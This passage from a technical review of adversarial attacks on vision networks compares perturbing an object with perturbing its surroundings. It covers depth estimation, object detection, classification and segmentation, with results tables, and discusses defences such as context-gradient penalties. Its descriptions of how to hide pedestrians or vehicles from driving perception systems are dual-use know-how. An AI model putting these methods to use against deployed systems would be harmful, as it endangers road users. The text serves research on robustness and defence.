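|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1% | 42% | about 87% |
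| DeepPruner | 1% | 60% | 100% |
| PSMNet | 3% | 97% | 100% |

Random noise with the same budgets had almost no effect. At the smallest budget, 0.002, the attack damaged PSMNet's predictions mostly in areas with little texture, such as sky, where matching the two images gives little information. At 0.02, attacks that took repeated steps also corrupted textured areas, where matching alone should have been enough.

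But these attacks were designed to cause any kind of error, and they could change both images everywhere. In examples with PSMNet, the shapes of cars and people tended to survive in the disparity map even though their disparities were wrong. A stereo network can therefore get every pixel wrong without hiding the person, whose shape is still recognisable in the output. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto found that perturbations transferred between stereo networks. Those computed for AANet transferred best, and AANet was also the hardest network to attack with perturbations computed for the others.

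Later work on stereo has mostly studied physical attacks. *DepthVanish* (2025) presents a patch that works both digitally and in print against networks such as RAFT-Stereo. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches optimised pixel by pixel transfer poorly between stereo designs. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) corrupted the output of a commercial stereo camera by contaminating just one of its two inputs, so a clean second view is not a reliable safeguard. None of these papers compares perturbing an object with perturbing its surroundings, so the expectation that stereo networks depend less on context remains untested.

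### Later attacks on the object alone

No published study appears to have repeated both tests on a depth network, single-image or stereo, and counted the successes. Several studies have run something close to one of the two tests.

*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) comes closest to a quantitative test of perturbations confined to the object. It used projected gradient descent to perturb the image of an object, with budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and placed the object in 100 randomly chosen background scenes. It tested Monodepth2 and a related network, DepthHints. The paper reports averages, whereas the 2020 study shows pictures. However, its smallest budget is 2.5 times the largest that Wong and colleagues allowed, and it has no matching attack on the surroundings.

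Most other attacks on the object have no budget, because they are meant for the physical world. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) used clearly visible printed patterns and aimed to disturb the depth only around the patch. Newer attacks affect a larger area. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024), a patch over one ninth of a car shifted the predicted depth by 18 m on average and affected more than 98% of the car. Most of the affected pixels were therefore outside the patch, so a network can use one part of a car to predict the depth of another.

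*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) covered simulated vehicles with an optimised texture to attack four networks. The texture changed the predicted depth of almost the entire vehicle, in effect removing it from the depth map. Robustdepth was the most resistant of the four, while Monodepth2 and DepthHints were highly vulnerable. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected a computed pattern of light onto real objects, which made parts of them disappear from the depth map.

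In 2020, the NeurIPS reviewer inferred from the inside-only failures that it would be difficult for a person to disappear by wearing "adversarial clothing". The vehicle textures suggest that this was too optimistic. They don't contradict the experiment, because a texture can change a pixel completely, while the 2020 attack could change it by only 5 levels.

### Later changes to the surroundings alone

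Baradad, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Background Prompting for Improved Object Depth*, changed only the background to improve the predicted depth of an object. They cut the object out with a mask, placed it on an artificial background, and optimised the background's pixels while the depth network stayed fixed. The loss covered only the object's pixels. The method is in effect an adversarial attack confined to the object's surroundings, except that it aims to make the prediction better and doesn't limit how much the background pixels can change.

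The backgrounds were learned from renderings of about 7,900 synthetic household objects. A single background shared by all objects worked surprisingly well, and the method improved the predicted depth of real objects for both convolutional and transformer networks. This improvement is better evidence of reliance on context than a few pictures, since it holds on average over several datasets. But the measure rescales each predicted object to fit the true one before comparing them. The results therefore show that the background affects an object's predicted shape, but provide little evidence about whether it can change the object's predicted distance.

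*Beware of Road Markings* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a patch on the road to attack depth networks. Liu, Wu and colleagues first computed the gradient of an object's average predicted depth with respect to every pixel in the image, for eight networks. Three were convolutional, including Monodepth2, and five were transformers, including one labelled "DeAny", apparently Depth Anything. All eight responded strongly to the road near the object, even when the road and the object did not touch. They suggest that this is due to perspective, because a road has roughly the same width all along its length, so its apparent width at any point gives a scale for the objects standing on it. *π-Jack*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, also presents a physical attack that exploits depth networks' reliance on perspective cues.

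Liu and colleagues then designed a patch that looks like an ordinary road marking and lies between the camera and the obstacle. They pasted pictures of cars, pedestrians and roadblocks into KITTI scenes and optimised the patch to raise the predicted depth of whichever obstacle appeared, without changing the obstacle's own pixels. The mean relative shift ratio across the eight networks was about 1.5. If this is the change divided by the original prediction, as the name suggests, the predicted depth rose to about 2.5 times its original value on average, and a pedestrian predicted at 10 m would appear at 25 m.

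That makes the patch much more practical than the 2020 perturbations, because one patch works on many obstacles. The task is also easier in some respects. The patch has no perturbation budget, the search has no term to keep the rest of the depth map unchanged, and any increase in the obstacle's average depth counts as progress, even if the obstacle doesn't blend into its background. The result shows that changes to the road can shift the predicted depth of an untouched pedestrian in newer networks too, but it doesn't establish that the pedestrian disappears.

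Research on the most recent depth models has otherwise used attacks on the whole image or changes that no attacker optimised. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested two depth models built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer. A whole-image attack designed for depth, with a budget of 8/255, raised error on indoor scenes from 0.49 to 2.60 for one model and from 0.46 to 2.74 for the other. Large-scale pretraining evidently did not make these models robust, but because the attack altered the whole image, the results don't show which region caused the errors.

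*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) measured errors on a single object while altering the scene around it, for models such as UniDepthV2, MoGe and DepthPro. DepthPro predicted the most detailed object depths but was less robust to the changes than the other models. Before scoring an object, the evaluation fits the prediction's scale and offset to that object alone. This cancels any error in the object's overall distance, so if a scene change shifted a pedestrian's predicted distance from 10 m to 25 m but kept the predicted shape intact, the measured error would not rise.

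## Perturbing only the object

In the depth experiments, inside-only perturbations removed some people completely and others only partly, but nobody counted how often each happened. Studies of object detection, which do give counts, show that an attacker who can alter only the object's part of the image can usually hide the object but has much more trouble making the detector label it as something else.

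### Hiding, mislabelling and inventing objects

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes candidate regions and then labels each one. They had full access to the model and used a perturbation budget of 10/255. Each attack aimed to hide an object, mislabel it as a randomly chosen category, or make an object appear where there was only background. They ran every attack twice, once on the whole image and once on only the target's labelled bounding box.

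The perturbation also had to evade the defence proposed in *Connecting the Dots*, which checks whether the objects in a picture belong together. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the detector, whether or not they passed this check. PASCAL VOC and COCO both contain everyday photographs, but COCO images have an average of 7.7 objects, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC.

| Goal | VOC, whole image | VOC, box only | COCO, whole image | COCO, box only |
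|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the object | 98.6% | 88.6% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Mislabel the object | 88.6% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 67.2% |
| Make an object appear | 68.2% | 34.5% | 66.4% | 43.1% |

On VOC, restricting the perturbation to the box lowered the success rate of the hiding attack by 10 points, the mislabelling attack by 22 and the appearing attack by 34. On COCO, the hiding attack's success rate did not change. The exact match is suspicious, because Yin and colleagues report 90.82% for hiding on COCO in three set-ups: perturbing the whole image, perturbing only the box, and using a perturbation computed on a substitute system. The same objects may have resisted every version of the attack, or the tables may contain a mistake, so the VOC figures are safer to rely on.

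Most of the attacks that fooled the detector also passed the check. When the perturbation had to stay in the box, the share that passed changed by about 2 points or less on VOC and rose by 3 to 5 points on COCO. Multiplying this share by the rate at which attacks fooled the detector gives the share of all attempts that did both. For hiding on COCO, that is 69% when the perturbation could cover the whole image and 74% when it had to stay in the box. The whole-image attacker could have made the same changes as the box-only attacker, so the difference must come from the search for a perturbation, not from an advantage in having fewer pixels.

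Confining the perturbation to the object weakens hiding attacks the least, which Yin and colleagues attribute to context. A street with one car fewer still looks like an ordinary street, so hiding a car generally doesn't make the scene inconsistent, whereas a television in a car park is odd. When their attack could use the whole image, it reduced such inconsistencies by changing other detections too. In one example it relabelled a car as a TV monitor and turned part of the car park into a table. In another it relabelled a car as a bicycle, and a person appeared on top of it. An attacker confined to the car's box has much less control over the rest of the scene.

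This explanation is incomplete, though. It predicts that box-only attacks would fail the check more often, but the drop was in how often they fooled the detector. The search may link the two, because its last stage alters the image to produce both the wrong label and a consistent context. With fewer pixels to change, the attack may have achieved a consistent context at the expense of the wrong label.

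Hiding an object is also easier than mislabelling it, because the detector only has to miss the object, while the mislabelling attack had to produce one particular category picked at random. On VOC, when the attack could perturb the whole image and did not try to evade the check, hiding worked 98.6% of the time, mislabelling 97.0% and making an object appear 90.5%. Making an object appear is probably hardest because the background contains little or no evidence for the object, so the perturbation has to supply it.

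The appearing attack isn't really an inside-only test, because the box contains no object. For the other two goals, the box includes some background, so a perturbation restricted to an object mask would cover fewer pixels and probably hide fewer than 89% of objects on VOC.

However, all the box-only figures come from the attack that also had to evade the check. When the attack could perturb the whole image, evading the check lowered the VOC fooling rate by 8 points for mislabelling and 22 for appearing, but did not lower it for hiding. An attack on a detector without this defence might therefore mislabel objects from inside their boxes more often than the table suggests.

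### Masking during or after the search

Li, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, report a much larger loss from confining a perturbation to objects. Their example is Oriented R-CNN, a detector that draws rotated boxes around objects in aerial photographs. They measured its accuracy with mAP50, the mean average precision when the area shared by a predicted box and the true one must be at least half the total area they cover together. A higher score under attack means a weaker attack.

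| Attack on Oriented R-CNN | mAP50, whole-image perturbation | mAP50, foreground only |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent on box positions | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| LGP, the paper's own attack | 4.0 | 19.0 |

The detector scored 83.3 on clean images. Projected gradient descent lowered the score by 73.3 points when it perturbed the whole image, but by only 28.9 points when it was confined to the foreground, which is about 39% of its full effect. LGP kept about 81% of its effect under the same restriction.

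The result depends on when the mask was applied, because masking a finished perturbation is a weaker attack than masking throughout the search. Li and colleagues warn that a simple mask "could destroy learned perturbations", which suggests that they applied it afterwards, but they don't say so. If they did apply it afterwards, the rise from 10.0 to 54.4 measures how much the original attack relied on background pixels. A search restricted to the foreground from the start might have found a much more effective perturbation.

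LGP's smaller loss fits this reading, because LGP already discourages changes to the background while it searches. Its penalty for altering the image is smallest at the centre of each object and grows with distance from it. The favoured area is a box 1.5 times the size of the labelled one, so it includes some of the surroundings. Once the attack has hidden an object, it drops that object's area and concentrates on the remaining objects. Much of the perturbation was therefore already on or near the objects, so masking the background removed less of it.

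Steering the perturbation towards objects also made the attack stronger. With a penalty spread evenly over the image, LGP left Oriented R-CNN with a score of 11.5. Centring the penalty on the objects lowered the score to 5.7, and dropping the objects already hidden lowered it to 4.0. Some of this gain probably came from larger changes to the image, since the object-centred penalty is weaker near the objects. FID, a measure of how much the altered images differ from the originals, rose from 0.177 to 0.268.

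In a test on Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues replaced the object-centred penalty with a plain limit on the size of the changes, which let the perturbation spread over the whole image. The score under attack fell from 1.5 to 1.1, compared with a clean score of 51.0. Changing the background evidently adds little to an attack that takes the objects into account while it searches. The test does not prove this for an attack confined strictly to the objects, because the penalty discourages changes outside them without forbidding them.

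The object-centred version of LGP worked on all sixteen detectors in the study, though not equally well. Of the two transformers, Deformable DETR, trained on everyday photographs, had its score fall from 60.7 to 12.3, and AO2-DETR, trained on aerial photographs, fell from 85.0 to 8.6. Convolutional detectors ended up between 0.8 and 23.1, so neither design was consistently harder to attack in this way.

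A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the detector missed the objects. The projected gradient attack in the table targeted the positions of the boxes, so it could ruin the score by shifting them. LGP is designed to hide objects, and there is evidence that it does. On Oriented R-CNN, the number of predicted boxes that closely matched a real object fell from 39,341 to 4,055, though some of the lost matches could be boxes that had shifted. Li and colleagues give no such count for the masked perturbations.

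These scores are not directly comparable with the 89% hiding rate in *ADC*, because Yin and colleagues attacked one chosen object at a time and counted successes, while mAP50 averages over every object in the test images. The aerial photographs also contain many small, crowded objects, so a mask around each one leaves the attacker few pixels. Separating these effects from the effect of the mask's timing would require running the same attack on the same detector with the mask applied at every step.

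### Classifiers: small changes and redrawn objects

Two findings in image classification appear to conflict. Borji found in 2021 that an attack became weaker when it could alter only the foreground. A 2026 AAAI study reports that changing only the object fooled a classifier 99.2% of the time.

Borji began with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small grayscale images of handwritten digits and clothes. He trained simple convolutional networks, some on the original images and others on objects placed in white noise. He then attacked the networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method and removed the part of the perturbation that fell on the background. This substantially raised their accuracy under attack on both datasets. Because the attack has only one step, removing the background perturbation during the attack or afterwards gives the same result.

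The second experiment used COCO photographs of ten kinds of object. Borji trained one classifier on whole photographs, one on bounding boxes and one on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. The classifiers correctly classified 66.9%, 78% and 80.3% of unperturbed test images, respectively. The one trained on cut-outs was also the most robust to both the one-step attack and five steps of projected gradient descent. It was even more robust when he removed the perturbation from the dark background.

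The attacker did worse when it could not change the pixels around the object, even though those pixels were dark and contained no scene that could support or contradict the object's label. The network still combines their values with values from the object, so an attacker who can change them has more ways to move the output. The result is therefore an effect of how much area the attacker can change. It does not show that intact natural surroundings protect an object, and it provides little evidence about whether the classifier uses context.

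Borji also compared whole photographs with crops around the labelled boxes, using 1,130 images from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and settings. He scaled both versions to 224 by 224 pixels, so the attack could change the same number of pixels in each. With a budget of 8/255, the one-step attack left ResNet-152, a convolutional classifier, with 1.2% accuracy on the whole photographs and 6.6% on the crops. With 2/255, the accuracies were 2.4% and 10.6%.

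The classifiers appear more robust on crops than on uncropped images, but some of the difference may arise because they were already 20 to 30 points more accurate on crops before any attack. The attack still succeeded on both. At the larger budget, ResNet-152 misclassified more than 93% of the crops, including some it would have got wrong without the attack. Cropping also removes most of the context, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing only the object.

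*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) redraws the object with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It first encodes the photograph in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works on. It locates the object with Stable Diffusion's attention maps, which indicate the parts of the picture associated with a word such as "lorikeet". It then regenerates the object's fine detail to push a classifier towards a wrong label, and keeps the original compressed values everywhere else.

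On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, this changed the label 99.2% of the time for ResNet-50, 99.5% for VGG-19 and 99.0% for ViT-B, a vision transformer. Zhao and colleagues also tried other masks against ResNet-50:

| Region that the attack could change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.5% |
| ObjectAdv's own mask | 99.2% |
| Mask from Segment Anything, a general segmentation model | 96.2% |
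| Mask from an earlier diffusion attack | 90.3% |
| Random mask | 84.6% |

Perturbing a random region changed the label in 84.6% of cases. So most of ObjectAdv's success comes from how freely it can change pixels, and choosing the right region raises the success rate by at most 15 points. The paper doesn't give the size of the random masks, so the exact contribution of the object's location is uncertain.

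ObjectAdv does not limit how much each pixel can change, which is probably the main reason its result differs from Borji's. Its images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 28 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10 levels over the whole picture. A perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel can't exceed 8 levels on this measure, even if it changes every pixel by the full amount. Some of the 10 levels may come from compressing and decoding the photograph, but the rest of the change is mostly on the object, where individual changes can be much larger than 8 levels.

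The attacks also differ in how they change the object. Borji's added a pattern computed from one to five gradients, while ObjectAdv uses 20 rounds of optimisation and a text prompt naming a similar category, so a lorikeet might acquire some of the detail of a cockatoo. Because this changes the visible evidence for the label, some successes are harder to interpret. Misclassifying a bird that now looks a little like a cockatoo is a less clear-cut mistake than misclassifying one under faint noise. Zhao and colleagues preserved the object's shape and the picture's layout, but judged the images with automatic quality scores rather than human viewers.

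Edge treatment matters much less. Redrawing an object can leave a visible seam around it, so ObjectAdv smooths the join. Without the smoothing, the attack succeeded slightly more often, at 99.4%, but FID worsened from 26.8 to 30.5. The smoothing therefore improves the image's appearance but does not explain the high success rate.

ObjectAdv is also a little less strict than the inside-only constraint defined here. Each value in Stable Diffusion's compressed image affects a block of pixels, so a mask applied to the compressed image has a coarse outline. Decoding can also spread changes slightly beyond the object. A strict test would restore every pixel outside the object mask to its original value.

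Confining a strong attack to the object can lower its success rate. The paper's best evidence is a comparison between DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion method that alters the whole image, and a version of it limited by a mask. In direct attacks on ResNet-50, the whole-image version succeeded 96.3% of the time and the masked version 92.1%. For ViT-B, the figures were 95.3% and 85.2%.

Confining the perturbation to the object reduced the success rate much more when Zhao and colleagues transferred the images made for ResNet-50 to five other classifiers. Averaged over the five, the success rate was 62% for the whole-image version and 37% for the masked one. Most of this gap came from heavily distorted images. When Zhao and colleagues excluded images that differed too much from the originals, the averages became 33% and 29%. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that the other classifiers take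 more of their evidence from the background.

### Segmentation: two masks that don't confine the perturbation

A segmentation network can use neighbouring objects to label a pixel. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, give the example of a bicycle, which a network segments more accurately when someone is riding it. They argue that such links also help the network resist attacks, because if a perturbation disrupts the bicycle's features, the network can still use the rider to identify the bicycle.

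The evidence comes from removing everything outside the target object. Attacks reduced mean intersection over union (mIoU) more on these images than on the full ones, both on PASCAL VOC and on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. This measure compares the predicted area of each category with the true area and averages over categories.

This supports the idea that surroundings limit what an attacker can do, but it doesn't measure the limit, because the rider is gone. In an inside-only test, the rider stays in the picture and the attacker has to overcome that evidence. An object on an empty background is also an unusual input for a network trained on complete scenes, which could make its prediction easier to change even if the network doesn't normally rely on the missing context.

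The paper's attack, SegTrans, uses masks differently. It computes a perturbation on a substitute network and transfers it to the network under attack. During the computation, the substitute's input is blacked out except for small squares scattered over the image. Song and colleagues redraw the squares repeatedly so that the perturbation doesn't rely too heavily on the full scene or on how one network processes it.

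The masks restrict the input during the search, but they don't confine the final perturbation or the loss to an object. As the squares move around, the changes build up over the whole image. The paper's quality scores confirm this. They correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 7.5 levels under a budget of 8, which is only possible if the attack changes nearly every pixel by almost the full budget.

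SegTrans is effective as a whole-image attack. With FCN as the substitute model, it reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ on PASCAL VOC by 62.6 points, from 75.6 to 13.0. Ordinary projected gradient descent reduced it by 37.9 points in the same setting, but changed the images by only about 3.3 levels on the same measure, so some of SegTrans's advantage may come from using more of its perturbation budget.

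*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, reports that attacks optimised on the foreground did more damage than attacks optimised on every pixel. It would be strange if this meant that perturbing only the object does more damage than perturbing the whole image, because a whole-image attack can always leave the background unchanged. With the same goal and a good enough search, it would do at least as much damage as an attack confined to the object.

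EroSeg, the attack built on this observation, masks the loss and not the perturbation, which can alter any part of the image by up to 8/255. It starts with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and gradually adds those with higher confidence. Errors on foreground pixels get a weight of 0.7 and errors on background pixels 0.3. For the comparison between foreground and background, the paper describes only which pixels the attack was optimised on, which also suggests a masked loss but doesn't rule out a masked perturbation.

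The choice of score helps explain why a loss on the foreground does more damage. PASCAL VOC has 20 object categories and one background category, and mIoU weights them equally. An attack that ruins only object labels can therefore directly affect 20 of the 21 categories. If the loss instead treats all pixels equally, much of it comes from the background, which usually covers a large area but counts as only one category.

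With full access to the network, EroSeg brought the mIoU on PASCAL VOC below 3% within ten steps. That makes it useful for adversarial training, which Song and colleagues designed it for, but the result doesn't show how well someone could erase a bicycle by changing only the bicycle. To measure that, one would have to multiply the perturbation by the bicycle's mask at every step, so that the rider stays unchanged, and count how many of the bicycle's pixels the network relabels as road.

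## Perturbing only the surroundings of an object in classification and detection

An image classifier can mislabel an object when only its surroundings are changed. In *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, Li and Chen (2020) attacked three convolutional classifiers that sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They changed only pixels outside the object's labelled bounding box, and each colour value could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 colour levels. The attack still changed the predicted label of more than 90% of the photographs.

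The attack relied only on the scores the network returned for perturbed images, so it didn't need the network's weights. For every pixel, it kept a probability for each of three changes (up by 0.05, down by 0.05 or none) and raised the probability of changes that reduced the correct category's margin over the next-highest score. Each round redrew the changes for about 1% of the pixels. The search ended when another category scored higher than the correct one or after 40,000 queries.

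| Network | Success, whole image | Success, outside the box | Average queries, whole image | Average queries, outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 100% | 90.1% | 845 | 4,275 |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 93.8% | 401 | 3,775 |
| VGG16bn | 100% | 94.7% | 251 | 3,104 |

Restricting the perturbation to pixels outside the object's bounding box lowered the attack's success rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points, but the attack needed 5 to 12 times as many queries. An attacker with access to the model's weights would probably do even better.

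Two features of the test make these rates look more alarming than they are. Li and Chen used only photographs in which the area outside the box was at least 10% of the image, which excluded pictures filled by the object. They also counted any wrong label as a success. In one of their whole-image examples, the label changed from Italian greyhound to whippet, a very similar breed. With 1,000 categories, there is often one this similar to the correct one, and it takes little evidence to switch the label to it.

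### Why a label is easier to move than a box

The evidence for a whole-image label can come from anywhere in the picture. ResNet50, for example, averages its features over a 7-by-7 grid of positions before it chooses a label. Suppose a dog covers 10 of the 49 positions, each of which scores "dog" 8 points above "cat", and the other 39 score the two equally. The average lead for "dog" is 80/49, or about 1.6 points. If an attacker shifts each of the other 39 positions 2.1 points towards "cat", their total of 81.9 points exceeds the 80 points for "dog", and the label changes even though the scores at the dog's own positions are unchanged.

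Adding evidence for a cat to the background can fool a classifier, but it doesn't remove a dog from a detector's output. It might produce a false cat, but the dog's box gets its score from features at the dog's location. The attacker has to alter those features from outside, through receptive fields that extend beyond the dog. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) makes a similar point about the original adversarial patch, which made classifiers label images "toaster". A classifier outputs only one label, so the patch could succeed partly by adding a very convincing toaster to the picture.

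### Lost objects and invented ones

A detector's mean average precision falls both when it misses real objects and when it reports false ones. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these two kinds of error. They perturbed small areas of background in COCO photographs and tested 13 detectors. Five were versions of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and for these the attack targeted the region proposal network, which suggests candidate boxes. The other eight, including SSD and YOLO, produce their boxes in a single stage, so the attack targeted the whole detector.

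Li and colleagues call the perturbed areas patches, but they limited how much the patches could change the image. The limits correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 4.5 levels for the two-stage detectors and 8 for the others. For each cluster of objects, the attack started with three small rectangles where gradients were large, each at least a fifth of the side of the largest object's box away from the objects. It then let the rectangles grow.

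The attack could pursue three goals. It could lower the scores of real objects, push their boxes out of position, or make the detector report objects in empty background. Averaging the published scores within each group of detectors gives the following, with a required overlap of 50% between predicted and true boxes:

| Attack on the background | Five two-stage detectors | Eight single-stage detectors |
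|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| Random noise | 61.7 | 48.8 |
| Lower the scores of real objects | 41.6 | 37.5 |
| Shift the boxes of real objects | 43.5 | 34.4 |
| Invent objects | 49.8 | 30.7 |
| All three goals | 36.3 | 27.8 |

Two-stage detectors lost 20 points from lowered scores on real objects and 12 points from invented objects. Single-stage detectors lost 12 and 18 points, respectively. Background perturbations can therefore make a detector miss real objects, but a large drop in a single-stage detector's score may come mostly from false boxes.

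The separation isn't perfect, because an attack meant to invent objects might also suppress real ones. Lowering a real object's score also has different effects in the two groups. A region proposal network only distinguishes objects from background, so lowering an object's score there tends to hide it. In a single-stage detector, the attack raised the score of whichever wrong category already scored highest. If that category was another kind of object, the real object was mislabelled rather than hidden.

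### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues wanted to measure only the objects that an attack makes a detector miss. They attacked YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC with a 100-by-100-pixel patch near the top-left corner of the image. For each of the 20 categories, they used only photographs in which no object of that category overlapped the patch. They averaged the 20 precision scores.

The attack lowered only category probabilities at the locations of real objects, because Saha and colleagues considered a detector that misses pedestrians more dangerous than one that reports too many. They discarded false detections at the patch because a patch detected as a train with high confidence could otherwise lower the score for trains even if the detector still found every real train. That lower score would not show whether the detector uses context.

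The attack computed a new patch for each photograph, in at most 250 steps.

| Content of the corner | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 76.04 |
| White patch | 76.33 |
| Random noise | 76.20 |
| Out-of-context patch | 75.93 |
| Optimised patch | 55.42 |

The three control patches show that covering the corner does no harm in itself, so the optimised pattern caused the 20-point drop. The controls provide little evidence about how YOLOv2 uses context in ordinary photographs. By category, the drop was 35 points for trains, 34 for aeroplanes, 16 for people and only 5 for dining tables.

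An attacker doesn't need to know the photograph in advance. Saha and colleagues also trained one universal patch per category on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half. Precision fell from 76.85 to 56.24, almost the same drop as with a new patch for each picture. (The clean score differs because this test used different sets of images.)

On KITTI, where the patched corner of the image rarely contains people or cars, universal patches reduced average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. The detector was trained on PASCAL VOC, not driving scenes, which may explain its modest scores without the patch.

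A second version of the attack lowered objectness instead, and precision fell from 76.04 to 58.49. This is better evidence that objects were hidden, because the detector discards a box with low enough objectness whatever its label. This version took up to 2,000 steps per photograph, eight times the limit for the main attack.

A third version was meant to give every object in a picture the same chosen label. Precision measured against those false labels rose only from 0 to 18.61. Mislabelling objects by perturbing only their surroundings is evidently hard, as it was for the box-only attacks in *ADC*.

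Lee and Kolter report a much larger drop. Their patch, between 80 and 120 pixels wide in a 416 by 416 image, cut YOLOv3's precision on COCO from 55.4 to 13.8. At the confidence threshold of 0.5 the detector uses for live video, precision fell from 40.9 to 7.2. But they placed the patch at random, so it could cover objects. The attack also raised the detector's whole training loss, which any kind of mistake increases, and in their plots the patch attracts most of the candidate boxes. Some of the drop could therefore come from covered objects and false detections, which Saha and colleagues took care to exclude.

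### Making the detector rely less on context

Saha and colleagues also changed the detector. If the patch works by exploiting context, a detector that uses less context should resist it better. They tested these versions of YOLOv2 with universal patches:

| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Final filters narrowed to 1×1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | none |
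| Penalty on gradients outside the box | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Training with pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on gradients at the input pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.5 |

Narrowing the filters is the cleanest test of the explanation. A 1×1 filter covers one position at a time, so using them in every layer after the sixteenth stops the receptive field from growing further. The patch then had no effect, as expected if most objects' receptive fields no longer reached the corner. A patch placed closer to the object might still work.

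The change lowered precision on clean images by 17 points, and the loss of context probably accounts for only part of the drop. Precision fell from 77.0 to 43.0 for sofas and from 87.6 to 54.5 for trains, but only from 79.5 to 74.0 for cars. A fixed, smaller receptive field may be too small to cover a large object. Saha and colleagues give this and the network's reduced capacity as reasons against the method.

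Their preferred defence adapts to the size of each object. During training, it measures how strongly each position in the sixteenth layer influences a detection's confidence y, and penalises influence from outside the box. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value at position (i, j) in channel k, the influence of that position and its share of the total are

$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad \hat\beta_{ij}=\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}.$$

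The extra loss is minus the sum of the shares of influence inside the box. If 30% of the influence comes from outside, the loss is −0.7. It reaches its minimum of −1 when all of the influence comes from inside.

This penalty nearly halved the damage from the patch and lowered precision on clean images by less than one point. It also raised the score from 55.42 to 61.31 when the attacker computed a new patch for each photograph.

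The defence can't fully remove the influence of context, because features inside the box at the sixteenth layer already contain some information from pixels outside it. The score of 64.84 might also overstate the improvement. The attack follows gradients, and the defence makes gradients outside the box small, so the attack may miss perturbations that would still fool the detector. An attack that only queries the detector, without using its gradients, would help check this.

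For the version trained with pasted objects, Saha and colleagues cut objects out of some training pictures and pasted them into others, where they often didn't belong. The patch lowered this detector's score by only 5 points, but its clean score was 11 points below the original's, so it still did worse under attack than the version with the gradient penalty. Adversarial training lowered both the clean score and the score under attack below the original detector's, and the 2,000-step version took almost six days.

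Filtering the input worked only against an attacker who didn't expect it. Blurring the image raised YOLOv2's score under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but patches trained with the blur in place brought it down to 53.25. A separate network recognised 98% of the patched images. When the attack was also designed to fool this network, the network recognised fewer than 6%, and YOLOv2's score was only 57.66.

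### Position, distance and viewing angle

A patch that works in one place may fail if moved slightly. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained universal patches to hide everything YOLOv3 could find in COCO photographs. They compared the number of detections on each patched image with the number when a white patch was in the same place. This corrects for objects the patch completely covers, but not for the effect of an adversarial pattern that covers only part of an object.

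A patch trained at the centre of the image removed about 95% of detections there. Moving it by one pixel cut this to around 18%. Patches trained at random positions removed 72.1%, or 73.5% when the position also varied among the images in each training batch.

Saha and colleagues trained and tested their universal patches at one fixed position, so those patches may be similarly fragile. Their result still shows that the corner can influence the detector's output elsewhere in the image, but it probably overstates the effect the same patch would have on a real wall, where it would never land on exactly the same pixels twice.

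Patch size also affects how many detections are removed. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested this on only eight images, patches under 60 by 60 pixels removed at most half of the detections, while patches of 100 by 100 removed over 90%.

Li and colleagues found that the attack weakened as they moved the perturbed areas away from the objects. In one example, a person disappeared from the model's output when the perturbation was close and gradually reappeared as it moved away. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a pixel's influence fades towards the edge of a receptive field.

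Small objects were also easier to suppress. In one version of Faster R-CNN, precision fell from 20.1 to 2.7 for the smallest of four size groups, but only from 70.4 to 64.3 for the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that the network's filters take in relatively more background around a small object. The pattern was different with the corner patch. Trains lost 35 points and bottles only 11, possibly because a large object extends closer to the corner.

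A patch that stays beside its target avoids some of these problems. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, designed a panel to go next to a stop sign without touching it. The panel moves and scales with the sign in the image, so the attacker doesn't have to hide distant objects with a patch fixed in one corner.

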